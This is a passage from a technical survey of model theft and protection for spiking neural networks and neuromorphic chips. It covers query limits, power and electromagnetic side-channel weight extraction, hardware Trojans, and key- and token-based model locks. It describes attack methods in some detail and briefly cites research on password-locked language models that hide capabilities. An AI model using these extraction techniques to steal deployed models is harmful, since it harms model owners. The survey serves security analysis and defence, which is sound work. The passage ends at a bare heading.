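Few studies have compared detectors and countermeasures. For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* finds that researchers have generally tested defences and evasions in isolation rather than over a whole attack.

### Limiting the number of queries

A rate limit slows extraction whatever the queries look like. At 1,000 queries a day, Moshruba and Parsa's attacker would need 102 days to use the full query budget. But an attacker can stop much earlier. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 86% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, which would take ten days at that rate. On MNIST, a surrogate trained only on the outputs for the 100 seed images agreed with Moshruba and Parsa's spiking target on 72.5% of test images. An attacker could shorten the wait further by using several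 accounts.

A query limit strict enough to hinder extraction can also interfere with normal use. A gesture sensor that classifies its input ten times a second makes 864,000 queries a day, and an attacker querying at that rate could make 102,400 queries in less than three hours.

A provider can also make clients do more work for each query instead of capping the number of queries. *Let Them Steal* mentions proof-of-work schemes, in which the client's computer has to do extra calculations to get an answer. The answers stay accurate, but a battery-powered client would use extra energy on every query.

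### When the attacker owns the device

Monitoring and rate limits depend on a provider who can refuse to answer queries, and an offline device has no such provider. A query limit built into the device that is low enough to stop its owner from copying the model would also stop many sensors from working normally.

Juuti and colleagues make the best case for monitoring on the device. They assume that secure hardware isolates the model from the device's owner as well as a remote server would. A detector inside that hardware would watch a single user, who could not open new accounts. It could also block the model after an alarm. The record of past queries would need about 2 MB for 6,000 images of digits or 28 MB for 6,000 images of traffic signs, which is little for a phone but probably too much for a small sensor chip.

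An attacker could buy several devices and divide the queries among them. Switching a device off would also erase its query record if the record is held in memory that needs power. Permanent memory would prevent this, but a false alarm could then cause a lasting shutdown for an honest owner, which would be unacceptable in a nerve implant or a drone. An access token built into the model avoids the need to judge queries, but it stops only people who lack the token, and a paying customer would have it.

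Restricting the output to a label still works offline, as long as the owner cannot read the other signals. Sorrentino and colleagues warn that manufacturers sometimes expose low-level signals for debugging or performance monitoring. If these include the output neurons' spikes or potentials, the owner can read the information that the restriction was meant to hide.

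## Reading a model out of a neuromorphic chip

The weights must be on the chip for the model to run, so an attacker who owns the device can try to read them from memory instead of relying on the model's outputs. The attacker can also try to infer them from side channels: the chip's power draw, electromagnetic emissions and spike timing. Researchers have recovered weights from spiking neurons running on programmable hardware, but apparently never from a commercial neuromorphic chip.

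### How power use gives away a weight

A digital circuit uses extra energy when its stored bits change. When a spike reaches a digital neuron, the number of bits that change depends on the old membrane potential and the weight added to it.

Suppose that an attacker knows the potential before each spike and wants to find a 4-bit weight. If the potential is 5 and the weight is 3, the stored value goes from 0101 to 1000 in binary, and three bits change. The attacker can make the same calculation for every possible weight and compare the predictions with measurements (the power readings here are invented):

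| Potential before the spike | Bits changed if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 6 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Correlation with the measurements | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.05 | |

The weight is almost certainly 3, since none of the other 15 possible values has a correlation above 0.48. This method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption keys. The attacker does not need to know how much power a changing bit uses, because the correlation depends only on the pattern. Real measurements are much noisier, so an attack usually takes hundreds or thousands of recordings, called traces.

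### Measuring one neuron among many

In *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons within Spiking Neural Networks*, Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2023) tried the method on a spiking layer they built on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The layer had 100 neurons working in parallel, with random 4-bit weights and no leak. The attacker controlled the input but could not access the memory.

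The attacker knows none of the weights at the start of such an attack, so Probst and colleagues sent spikes to two inputs in varying order and guessed both weights together, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. They looked at the potential at 20 clock cycles after a reset. By then, different spike sequences had produced many different sums.

The power consumption of the whole chip did not reveal the weights, even with 2 million traces. All 100 neurons receive the same spikes and update their potentials simultaneously. If each contributes equally and independently to the variation in power, the neuron under attack accounts for only 1% of that variation. More traces reduce random measurement noise, but they do not remove the other neurons' contribution, which is the same whenever an input sequence repeats. With two inputs, the potential can change in only 420 different ways at the chosen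 moment.

Probst and colleagues also simulated the attack without measurement noise. With 100 parallel neurons, the correct pair of weights was among the four best guesses (two bits or less of remaining uncertainty) in only about 4.4% of cases. Picking four of the 256 pairs at random would succeed 1.6% of the time.

Conventional networks on parallel hardware have the same property. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) simulated such hardware and found that the signal from one unit approached zero once more than 16 units worked in parallel.

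Local measurement solves the problem. Changing currents produce electromagnetic fields, and a small probe close to the silicon mainly picks up the circuits beneath it. Probst and colleagues opened the chip's package and used such a probe to isolate a single neuron. They then identified the correct weights from about 2,000 traces.

Finding the neuron's threshold took only about 200 traces. Once the attacker knows the weights, they can use each guess at the threshold to predict when the neuron will fire and reset, and a wrong guess soon gives a potential very different from the real one. The attack can't always find the exact threshold. If a neuron's only weights are 20 and 30, its potential is always a multiple of ten, so the copy behaves the same with a threshold of 42 or 45 and the attacker cannot tell which is correct.

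### From one neuron to a whole network

An attacker who has recovered every weight and threshold in the first layer can calculate which spikes that layer will send to the second for any input. These spikes are the second layer's inputs, so the attacker can repeat the method there and continue layer by layer. The attacker can also learn how many neurons a layer has. If a neuron does not receive the spikes the attacker assumes, no guess at its weights produces a clear correlation, so the attacker can tell that the neuron belongs to another layer.

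The published measurements come from a single layer. Probst and colleagues say that results for later layers look the same, but do not show them. An undetected mistake in the first layer would make some predictions for the second layer wrong, so errors could accumulate in a deep network.

The attacker's work also grows with the size of the network. A layer of 100 neurons that each receive a 784-pixel MNIST image has 78,400 weights, or 39,200 pairs, and the attacker must position the probe for each neuron. This is slow but easy to automate, and it gives the attacker the target's own parameters, which are better than a surrogate model.

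A leak would complicate the calculation slightly, since the attacker would have to include the leak factor in the predictions. Some commercial chips, such as Akida, omit the leak, so their neurons are more like the ones in this experiment.

### Masking and shuffling

*Masking* splits a secret value into random parts. A chip might process a weight of 3 as 12 and −9 in one run and as 5 and −2 in the next. The parts add up to 3, but neither reveals the weight by itself. Masked values are easy to add, but comparing the potential with the threshold depends on the complete sum, so the chip needs extra circuits to make the comparison without exposing that sum.

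*Shuffling* randomizes the order of operations, so the attacker does not know which weight the chip is processing at a given moment. Shuffling can also change a spiking network's answers. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 5 and receives spikes with weights of 6 and −3. The neuron fires if the 6 comes first, but if the −3 comes first, its potential never rises above 3. A chip that shuffles its inputs therefore has to add all the weights for a time step before it checks the threshold.

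Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2025) developed a more robust attack in *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons Within Spiking Neural Networks*, a journal article with almost the same title as their earlier paper. They tested the attack with measurements from an FPGA. They also found that masking and shuffling are both effective against it, but with limitations.

Such protection can greatly increase a chip's area and energy use. Sorrentino and colleagues list the overheads of two defences for a digital chip that computes in its memory, balancing its power use and blinding, which is related to masking. In simulation, one design added 44% to the chip's area and 89.8% to its energy use, and the other added 214% and 356%. Using more than four times as much energy would remove much of the reason for choosing a neuromorphic chip.

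### What the timing of spikes reveals

A neuron with a larger input weight reaches its threshold sooner and fires more often. Caetano Garaffa, Aljuffri and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing the Secrets of Spiking Neural Networks*, used this to infer weights in Izhikevich neurons, which have a second variable that imitates a biological cell's recovery after a spike. They simulated a neuron with each of the 131,072 possible weights at five input rates and recorded how often it fired. To find an unknown weight, they looked up the neuron's firing rates in the resulting table. The method correctly identified all three weights they tested.

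Weights below 50 never made the neuron fire, even at the highest input rate, so this method cannot distinguish them. They could still matter in a network, where many small inputs add up. The attacker also has to see when each neuron fires, which a normal device does not reveal.

Power measurements can supply part of this information. Caetano Garaffa and colleagues ran up to 60 neurons on an FPGA and trained a conventional neural network to count how many fired simultaneously, from zero to five. Its count was right in 88.77% of validation cases overall, ranging from every case with five neurons or fewer to 79.65% with 60.

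The count does not show which neurons fired. Caetano Garaffa and colleagues propose separating the combined spikes into regular sequences and matching each to a weight, but they did not carry out the full attack. They consider it suitable only for the first layer, because the attacker cannot control the inputs to deeper layers or see how those layers are connected.

Goswami, Das and Suri (2024) later measured a larger network on an FPGA. In *Experimental Investigation of Side-Channel Attacks on Neuromorphic Spiking Neural Networks*, they began with two layers and then moved to a convolutional spiking network trained on Fashion-MNIST. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, the power traces revealed how many neurons fired and gave clues about whether weights were positive or negative. This information is far less than a copy of the model, but it could reduce the number of guesses another attack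 needs.

### Analogue neurons

An analogue neuron holds its membrane potential as a voltage on a capacitor instead of as a number. *SCANN* (Nagarajan, Roy and colleagues, 2023) simulated two-layer circuits of such neurons, mostly with three neurons per layer. Each spike caused a pair of peaks in the supply current, and the pattern of peaks showed whether only the input had spiked or whether the first or second layer had fired too.

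The weights in this circuit are resistors. A higher resistance lets less current through, so the neuron takes longer to fire. The average power also rises, because the neuron's amplifier draws a small current while the capacitor is charging. An attacker could compare the measurements with templates, which are reference results from simulations or test chips with known settings.

The average power showed roughly what share of the resistors had high values, but not the value of each one. A slow neuron could have a high threshold or a large capacitor instead of high resistances. Nagarajan and colleagues varied these properties separately, but an attacker would face all of them at once. The templates also apply only to a particular input and wiring.

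Nagarajan and colleagues propose two defences:

- **Varied thresholds.** Smaller transistors in the amplifier differ more from one another because of manufacturing variation, so the neurons' thresholds differ too. In simulation, the median power then stayed almost the same whatever the weights were. The variation can make the network less accurate, but Nagarajan and colleagues give no figure for the loss.
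- **Camouflage neurons.** The designer adds dummy neurons that fire at random and connect to nothing. Adding 10% more neurons weakened the relationship between power and the network's properties without affecting its answers, and raised power consumption by about 10%.

The tests of both defences measured changes in average power, not whether an attacker could still recover the design. An attacker could repeat the same input many times and average the traces, which would turn the dummy neurons' random activity into a nearly constant background.

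In *FlexSpy*, Sapui, Pal and Tahoori (2026) simulated spiking circuits on flexible plastic. Such circuits usually lack the packaging and metal layers that shield ordinary chips. They used only the supply current to estimate how often each layer fired and, with 87.3% accuracy, how many connections were active at a time. They did not try to recover individual weights. A comparable network without spikes leaked less because its current changed more smoothly.

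Sapui and colleagues randomly shifted the spikes by up to 5% and added a small balancing current whenever a connection was active. Together, these reduced leakage by 50% to 70% across six data sets. They increased power use by 7% to 9% and area by 3.5% to 5%, and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Balancing accounted for most of the reduction in leakage. In the part of the circuit that leaked most, the traces originally contained 55% of the information about the secret. Shifting the spikes reduced this to 43%, balancing to 22%, and both together to 17%. An attacker could still collect more traces to make up for the weaker signal.

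### Reading weights from memory that keeps its contents

A memristor stores a weight as electrical conductance and keeps it without power. Memristors are arranged in a grid called a crossbar. A voltage on a row produces a current through each memristor equal to the voltage times the conductance, and each column adds up the currents. If one row is at 0.1 V, the other rows are at zero, and a column's current is 5 microamperes, the memristor where that row and column cross has a conductance of 50 microsiemens. An attacker who can select rows and measure columns can therefore read the weights directly, without statistical analysis.

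The chip's own circuits can make this easier. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (2020) points out that the converters beside the memory can measure individual cells, because the manufacturer uses them to check the weights after loading a model. An attacker could probe the converters' digital output and program the same weights into another chip. The *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* warns that this attack remains possible even if the attacker can't access the cells themselves, though the attacker it considers is a state with an advanced laboratory.

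*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) notes that probing is destructive because touching one cell can damage its neighbours. An attacker may therefore need several devices. The main defence is to encrypt or scramble the stored weights with a secret key. Wong and colleagues propose this, as do Rahman and Burleson (2025) in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*. But if the chip decrypts the weights before using them, at least one layer is readable while it runs.

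Wu and colleagues designed an attack for that moment. It relies on a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that a dishonest designer or factory adds to the chip. When a particular input pattern activates the Trojan, it silences all but one of the circuits that convert column currents into spikes. The power consumption of the whole chip then depends mostly on a single weight, so the attacker needs no local probe.

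In simulations of a digit classifier with about 41,000 weights, this method recovered more than 90% of the weights in each of four kinds of memory if the converters were precise enough. The remaining weights were mostly too small to trigger a spike. With 5-bit converters, the copies' accuracy differed from the original's by less than 2.65 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues estimate that filling the chip's layout so that nobody can insert a Trojan would add roughly 10% to its power use and area. Coarser converters also make the weights harder to recover, but they limit which networks the chip can run. In one kind of memory, reducing converter precision by two bits cut the share of weights recovered from 97.1% to 64.1%.

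Chips that use SRAM, such as Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, lose their weights when switched off, so the device must reload them from other storage at each start. An attacker can target that storage or the connection to it. SRAM still retains faint traces of its contents after power is removed. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an experiment on ordinary commercial devices in which long-stored data aged the transistors unevenly, and the memory's state at power-on later revealed secrets.

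A running SRAM chip can also leak its weights through power use. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered all the 4-bit weights from a simulation of a small digital chip that computes in its memory. The attack used inputs that activated one weight at a time, so that power use depended on how many of that weight's bits were 1. Adding a known weight distinguished weights with the same count: 7, 11, 13 and 14 all have three 1 bits, but adding 1 gives 8, 12, 14 and 15, which have one, two, three and four. The simulation had no measurement noise. The chip was not a spiking design, but sending a spike to a single input would isolate a weight in much the same way.

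### Which attacks have worked on real hardware

The strongest evidence for extracting spiking parameters comes from FPGAs:

| Study | Target | What the attack revealed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probst and colleagues | 100 digital neurons | Weights and thresholds | Measured on an FPGA |
| Caetano Garaffa and colleagues, power | Up to 60 Izhikevich neurons | Number of simultaneous spikes | Measured on an FPGA |
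| Caetano Garaffa and colleagues, timing | One Izhikevich neuron | Three weights | Simulation |
| Goswami and colleagues | Convolutional spiking network | Number of firing neurons, clues to the sign of weights | Measured on an FPGA |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Small analogue network | General properties of the design | Simulation |
| Sapui and colleagues | Flexible analogue networks | Firing rates and active connections | Simulation |
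| Wu and colleagues | Crossbar with a hardware Trojan | Over 90% of weights | Simulation |
| Mir and colleagues | Digital in-memory chip | All weights | Simulation |

None of these attacks targeted a commercial neuromorphic chip, and nobody seems to have published a model extraction from one. Wu and colleagues used simulations because no suitable commercial chip was openly available. Sorrentino and colleagues consider power leakage the best-supported physical threat to neuromorphic hardware, but find that measurements on manufactured chips are still limited.

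Such measurements of in-memory computing chips are recent. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) used simulated power traces to recover a conventional network's architecture. *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) reported the first power analysis of a manufactured analogue in-memory chip. It reconstructed medical images that the chip was processing, with a similarity score of up to 0.71 out of 1, but did not extract weights. The chip was an experimental design running a conventional network, but the attack shows that the signal can survive the imperfections of real analogue circuits.

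Commercial chips could be harder to attack than the FPGA in some respects, because the attacker may not know where a neuron's circuits are and because traces are harder to align on chips without a common clock. Other features could make them easier to attack. On Loihi 2, for example, each core processes thousands of neurons largely in turn, so a probe above one core might pick up fewer simultaneous updates than the whole-chip measurements that Probst and colleagues tried without success. An attacker who can buy a second chip of the same type could also load it with a network of known weights and learn what its emissions look like before attacking the real target.

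## Encrypting or locking a model so that a stolen copy fails

If an owner cannot stop a thief from reading a model's weights, they can try to make the weights useless without a secret. SNNGX, by Wong and colleagues, stores a deliberately damaged model on the chip and repairs it with a secret key during computation. SpikeTimer, by Yang and colleagues, trains a model to answer correctly only if a secret pattern, called a token, appears at the right time in the input. Researchers call such schemes active protection because they aim to prevent unauthorised use. A watermark is passive protection because the stolen copy still works normally and the owner has to prove the theft afterwards.

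### Finding the bits that matter

A chip that encrypts all its weights has to decrypt all of them before use. In memristor memory this uses energy, and Sorrentino and colleagues point out that repeated encryption and decryption can shorten the life of the devices. Wong and colleagues therefore encrypt as few bits as possible.

The method stores each weight as an 8-bit number and flips only sign bits. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the weight 3 is 00000011. Flipping the first bit, which is the sign bit, gives 10000011, or −125.

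Flipping sign bits at random does little damage. In the N-MNIST network, 50 random flips lowered accuracy only slightly. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that random sign flips typically have a negligible effect on conventional networks too, but that a few well-chosen ones are ruinous.

Choosing the bits by gradient also failed. Training has already brought the error close to a minimum, where the gradient nearly vanishes, and the spike function makes derivatives unreliable. Wong and colleagues use a genetic algorithm instead, which needs only the model's accuracy:

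1. Create 100 candidate versions of one layer's sign bits. Flip every bit in each candidate, then restore a random 5%.
2. Run the network with each candidate on a few labelled examples and compute a score.
3. Keep the 60% of candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Fill the empty places with the children of random pairs. Each child takes every bit from one parent or the other at random.
5. Restore some of the flipped bits, each with a probability of 5%.
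6. Return to step 2. For N-MNIST, the search runs for 120 rounds.

The positions where the best candidate differs from the original are the key. The score, or fitness, is:

score = ε × a, if d ≤ ε

score = d + d × a, if d > ε

Here d is the number of flipped bits, a is the accuracy on the examples (from 0 to 1) and ε is the largest number of flips the owner wants. If ε is 50, a candidate with 200 flips and an accuracy of 0.1 scores 220, while one with 60 flips and an accuracy of 0.9 has the better (lower) score of 114, although it does far less damage. The search therefore reduces the number of flips first. Once candidates are within the limit, the score depends only on accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.1 scores 5 and an accuracy of 0.9 scores 45.

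The N-MNIST network's output layer has 5,120 weights. If 5% of the flips disappear in each round, 50 remain after about 90 rounds. Wong and colleagues add a margin of 35% to give the search time to settle.

These are the results on five data sets:

| Data set | Flipped bits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing among equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 37 | 98.1% | 19.7% | 10% |
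| DVS128 Gesture | 17 | 91.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Brain signals (EEGMMIDB) | 77 | 86.2% | 48.9% | 50% |
| Braille letters, read by touch | 10 | 99.0% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Speech (SHD) | 230 | 65.6% | 19.6% | 5% |

Wong and colleagues describe all five results as near-random. That is true for the gesture and brain-signal models, but the damaged Braille model is still right seven times as often as random guessing. Random encryption needed about 820,000 bits to damage the N-MNIST model as much as these 37 bits did.

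The search used between 4 and 32 labelled examples. Wong and colleagues recommend at least one per class, because the damage can miss classes that have no example. When they used 8 examples for the ten digits, the model still classified about two digits normally.

### Repairing the model while it computes

The chip keeps the key in a separate secure memory. A conventional design would decrypt the weights and write them back before using them. SNNGX multiplies first and decrypts afterwards. For an input bit x and a flipped weight bit w′, it uses the identity

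x AND (NOT w′) = (x AND w′) XOR x

Without a spike, x is 0 and both sides are 0. With a spike, both sides equal the opposite of the stored bit, which is the original value. The repaired weight never returns to main memory, so a thief who reads that memory finds only the damaged model.

In circuit simulations, the decryption circuits took up 4.7% of the chip's area and added no delay, although they limited the clock to 25 MHz. Wong and colleagues report that decryption used 59 to 6,780 times less energy than random encryption with rewriting. Decrypting one bit takes 14.75 picojoules, compared with about 1 picojoule to rewrite a memory cell, so the saving comes entirely from the smaller number of bits.

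The scheme fails if the thief can also read the secure memory, and it does not stop side-channel attacks on the running chip, which computes with the repaired values. If every device has the same key, one leak exposes them all. An owner could run the search again to give each device a different key, but a thief with three differently encrypted chips could then compare their sign bits and take the majority value at each position. This would recover the original model except where two keys flip the same bit.

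### How long it takes to guess the key

A thief who knows the method but not the key can try flipping sign bits back. A layer with n weights has 2ⁿ possible combinations of sign flips, too many to search even for the 150 weights in the first layer of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. But a thief who expects only a few flips can start with the combinations that flip the fewest weights, and there are about 612 million ways to flip up to five of 150.

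The thief may not need the whole key either. In the gesture network, SNNGX flips 17 of the first layer's 1,152 weights. Wong and colleagues found that restoring the right five raises the accuracy to about 40%. To estimate how long a thief would need to find those five, they divide the peak speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, 82.6 trillion operations per second, by the 0.012 trillion operations needed to run the network once, which gives about 6,900 trials per second.

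Their published times do not follow from that speed:

| Bits restored, at most | Combinations | Time at 6,900 trials per second | Time in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.68 × 10¹³ | 77 years | 27 years |
| 8 | 7.6 × 10¹⁹ | 350 million years | 270 million years |
| 17 | 2.8 × 10³⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ years | not given |

The corrected times do not change the paper's conclusion that five bits are too few to defeat an exhaustive search and eight are enough. A thousand graphics cards would cut the five-bit search from 77 years to 28 days, but the eight-bit search only from 350 million years to 350,000 years. One card at the same speed would take about a day to try the 612 million combinations for LeNet-5. Real attacks would be slower, because no card reaches its peak speed and the thief needs several recordings to judge each combination.

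Wong and colleagues recommend encrypting at least 30 weights in any layer. When the damage is spread over more flips, a thief has to restore more of them before the accuracy recovers. A second key for the gesture network, with 22 flips instead of 17, was much harder to exploit by partial recovery. The number 30 is a safety margin based on this comparison, and no proof supports it. Two of the paper's five networks, those for gestures and Braille, have fewer than 30 flips and so don't meet its recommendation.

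All these times assume that the thief guesses blindly. A thief with a few labelled examples could instead run the genetic algorithm in reverse, keeping the candidates that raise accuracy. This might be difficult, because no single flip in the gesture network has much effect by itself. Wong and colleagues don't test this attack, only exhaustive search.

A thief might also recognise the flipped weights by their size. Wong and colleagues plotted the encrypted weights in two layers and found them scattered across the ordinary range of values. This counts against such an attack only if the plot shows the weights after the flip. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, and in two's complement a flipped sign bit turns a small weight into one of the largest in the layer. The thief could then try flipping back the extreme weights first. In a format that stores sign and size separately,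 3 would become −3, and its size would not reveal the flip.

### When the thief can retrain

Wong and colleagues assume that a thief cannot retrain the stolen weights. If retraining is possible, the thief may not need the key. The N-MNIST network has about 1.19 million weights, and all 37 flips are in the output layer. The thief could replace that layer's 5,120 weights with newly trained ones and keep the other 99.6% of the model. This should take far less data than training the whole network.

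Experiments on conventional networks suggest that single-layer protection is weak against retraining. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) altered 876 of the 28 million weights in an image classifier and kept the original values in secure hardware. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.4% to 10.8%. A thief who fine-tuned the damaged model on 10% of the training data could raise it to only 48.8%, because the alterations were spread over many layers. Altering only the first layer also made accuracy collapse, but fine-tuning undid the damage. Altering only the last layer barely reduced accuracy, even before fine-tuning.

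*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) likewise found that encrypting several layers resists fine-tuning better than encrypting one, and that encrypting only the first convolutional layer gives the least resistance. SNNGX encrypts a single layer, normally the first or the last.

Some encrypted models resist fine-tuning. *AdvParams* (2021) reports accuracies of only 44% to 62% on three image data sets after 100 passes through the thief's data. But attacks have improved since then. Zhou, Li and colleagues attacked the kind of sparse weight change that NNSplitter uses in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026). They raised a protected image classifier's accuracy from 1.94% to 90.28%, close to the 90.44% they reached with unprotected weights. The attack needed no more labelled data than 1% of the size of the original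 training set.

Part of this attack compares the stolen weights with the public model the owner started from and treats the largest differences as likely alterations. This step would not work on most spiking networks, because a small network trained from scratch has no public model to compare it with.

However, anyone with a working device can get labels as the thief in this attack does, by querying the protected model. An SNNGX chip can be queried in the same way because it repairs its own model and gives normal outputs. A thief with a brain-signal classifier could record their own brain signals, label them with the device and retrain the stolen weights on the results, without using the owner's private data or breaching patient confidentiality. Wong and colleagues do not test such an attack, so their results show only that the stolen weights fail when used unchanged.

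Encrypting more of the model would leave the thief with more to relearn. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a scheme by Zou and colleagues that inverts all the bits in selected columns of a memristor crossbar and can add decoy weights. The key lists the columns that the chip must invert back. The scheme changes many more weights than SNNGX does.

### A token in the event stream

SpikeTimer needs no special hardware, because the lock is part of the trained model. Yang and colleagues divide each event recording into 16 frames, group these into time slices, and choose one slice, such as the first eight frames, as the authorised slice. A user adds the token to that slice before giving the recording to the model.

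Training uses three versions of the original recordings:

- **Authorised data** has the token in the authorised slice and keeps the correct label.
- **No-token data** has no token and carries a misleading label.
- **Full-token data** has the token in every slice and also carries a misleading label.

The full-token data prevents a thief who has the token from adding it to every slice. In a test on N-MNIST without this data, the model classified recordings with the token in every slice almost perfectly. It also classified token-free recordings almost perfectly until Yang and colleagues included the no-token data. A 5% share of no-token data was enough to suppress the correct answers.

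The training program minimises a loss with four parts:

L = 0.8 × L(auth) + 0.1 × L(no) + 0.05 × L(full) + 0.05 × L(cl)

The first three parts measure the squared difference between the output neurons' firing rates and the desired label for each type of data. L(cl) is smaller when the network's activity just before the final layer for authorised recordings is close to the average activity there for the no-token and full-token data. Yang and colleagues call this a contrastive loss and include it to make the model more robust. Contrastive losses usually push some groups of data apart, but this one only pulls groups together.

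The token can take three forms. A *static token* is a rectangle in a fixed place, with sides a tenth as long as the frame's, or 3 × 3 pixels on N-MNIST. A *moving token* is a square that shifts from frame to frame. A *noise token* is a set of scattered spikes, with a 1% chance of one at each position, or about 23 per N-MNIST frame.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The ranges cover the three token types:

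| Data set | Unprotected model | Token in right slice | No token | Token in wrong slice | Token in all slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.2 | 99.0–99.1 | 8.6–8.9 | 8.4–8.9 | 8.7–9.3 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 81.1 | 80.4–80.9 | 9.3–11.7 | 8.4–12.7 | 12.4–17.9 |
| DVS128 Gesture | 93.7 | 92.6–93.2 | 6.8–16.3 | 6.7–10.4 | 10.5–25.9 |
| N-Caltech101 | 84.2 | 81.9–83.7 | 6.5–7.9 | 7.7–8.5 | 9.6–10.9 |
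| DailyDVS-200 | 35.6 | 33.2–34.9 | 3.4–5.2 | 2.9–3.3 | 5.3–7.6 |

CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101 are event-camera versions of photograph collections, and DailyDVS-200 contains recordings of 200 everyday actions. The lock lowers accuracy for legitimate users by at most 2.4 percentage points. The lock is weakest on gestures, where a thief who adds a static or moving token to every slice gets about 25% of the labels right.

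The lock also fails when the authorised slice is too short. On CIFAR10-DVS, a model with one authorised frame still classified 63.2% of token-free recordings correctly. With eight authorised frames, this fell to 10.9%. In a 16-frame recording, a slice that long leaves the owner little choice about where to put it.

Timing does not seem to be the main reason SpikeTimer works. Yang and colleagues also adapted M-LOCK, an older lock for conventional networks that requires a token but no particular timing. Without the token, accuracy was 9.8% on N-MNIST and 11.2% on CIFAR10-DVS, only about one percentage point higher than with SpikeTimer.

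### Guessing or reconstructing the token

A thief who has the token can quickly find the right slice, because sixteen frames contain only 136 possible unbroken slices. Keeping the slice secret therefore adds about seven bits of security, and the rest has to come from the token.

A static token is not much harder to guess if the thief knows its size. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a 34 × 34 N-MNIST frame in 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions. Yang and colleagues allow four polarity settings, which gives 4,096 tokens, or 557,056 combinations of token and slice. Their model takes 2.27 milliseconds per recording, so a thief with the weights could try every combination in about 21 minutes. For the larger frames in DVS128 Gesture, the search would take about 8.4 hours. The thief could tell that a combination worked by checking whether the model labelled known recordings correctly.

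Noise tokens allow far more possibilities, roughly 10⁵⁵ for 23 spikes in a single N-MNIST frame. This number matters only if the model requires one exact pattern. If it accepts any pattern with about the right density of spikes, a thief can make a working token in seconds. Yang and colleagues do not report what happens when someone uses the wrong noise pattern.

A thief could try to reconstruct the token from the model. The attack tested adapts a method for finding malicious backdoors in conventional networks and reconstructs a token for each slice. With reconstructed static tokens, the model classified 32.0% of N-MNIST recordings correctly, compared with about 9% without a token. It classified 19.8% correctly on CIFAR10-DVS and 21.5% on DVS128 Gesture. Reconstructed moving and noise tokens gave accuracies between 8.9% and 13.1% on the three data sets.

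The test by Yang and colleagues does not show that the token was unrecoverable, although they conclude from its low accuracies that the attack fails. The test adds the reconstructed tokens to the whole recording, a pattern the model is trained to reject. On N-MNIST, even the genuine token gives only about 9% accuracy when it appears in every slice. A sensible thief would try the reconstructed token in one slice at a time.

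### Whether the locked model holds usable knowledge

Yang and colleagues argue that a thief gains nothing by fine-tuning or pruning a locked model because, in their view, the model "inherently does not encode explicit, extractable classification knowledge for regular data".

But the same weights classify a digit correctly once a 3 × 3 patch appears in half the frames. The patch contains no information about which digit it is, so the network must get that from the rest of the recording. The weights therefore already encode how to recognise digits, and the lock determines whether the correct answer reaches the output. A thief has to weaken the lock but does not have to retrain the network to recognise digits.

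The fine-tuning test does not address this possibility. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR10-DVS model on gestures and the gesture model on CIFAR10-DVS. Both models learned the new task, while their accuracy on token-free recordings from the original task stayed low. That low accuracy is little evidence that the lock is secure, because there is no reason to expect training on hand gestures to make a model label aeroplanes correctly. The test does show that a thief can adapt the stolen network to a new task without the token.

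The obvious attack is to fine-tune the gesture model on token-free gestures with correct labels. Yang and colleagues exclude this attack because a thief with the private training data could train a new model instead. This argument holds only if unlocking a model takes about as much data as training one.

Research on language models suggests that unlocking can take much less. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. For tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. For multiple-choice questions, which are more like classification, recovery took a few hundred.

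The comparison is imperfect because most of these language models had learned from large amounts of text before the researchers locked them, whereas SpikeTimer trains the classifier and the lock together. However, Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some models during their original training and found broadly similar results.

A conventional image classifier was harder to unlock. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), a thief who fine-tunes a CIFAR-10 model with an incorrect key reaches 12.7% accuracy with 100 images, 46.7% with 1,000 and 86.3% with 10,000, a fifth of the training set. If SpikeTimer behaves like this model, a few hundred recordings would not be enough to unlock it. A direct test would be to fine-tune a SpikeTimer model on different numbers of correctly labelled, token-free recordings and train a new network on the same recordings. The difference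 in accuracy would show how much the thief gains from the stolen model.

Pruning is a weaker attack on SpikeTimer because it gives the model no correct labels to learn from and so has little chance of correcting its wrong answers. On N-MNIST, deleting weights did not raise accuracy on token-free recordings at any level of pruning. Accuracy with the correct token stayed high until Yang and colleagues had removed about 30% to 50% of the network.

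### What happens when the secret leaks

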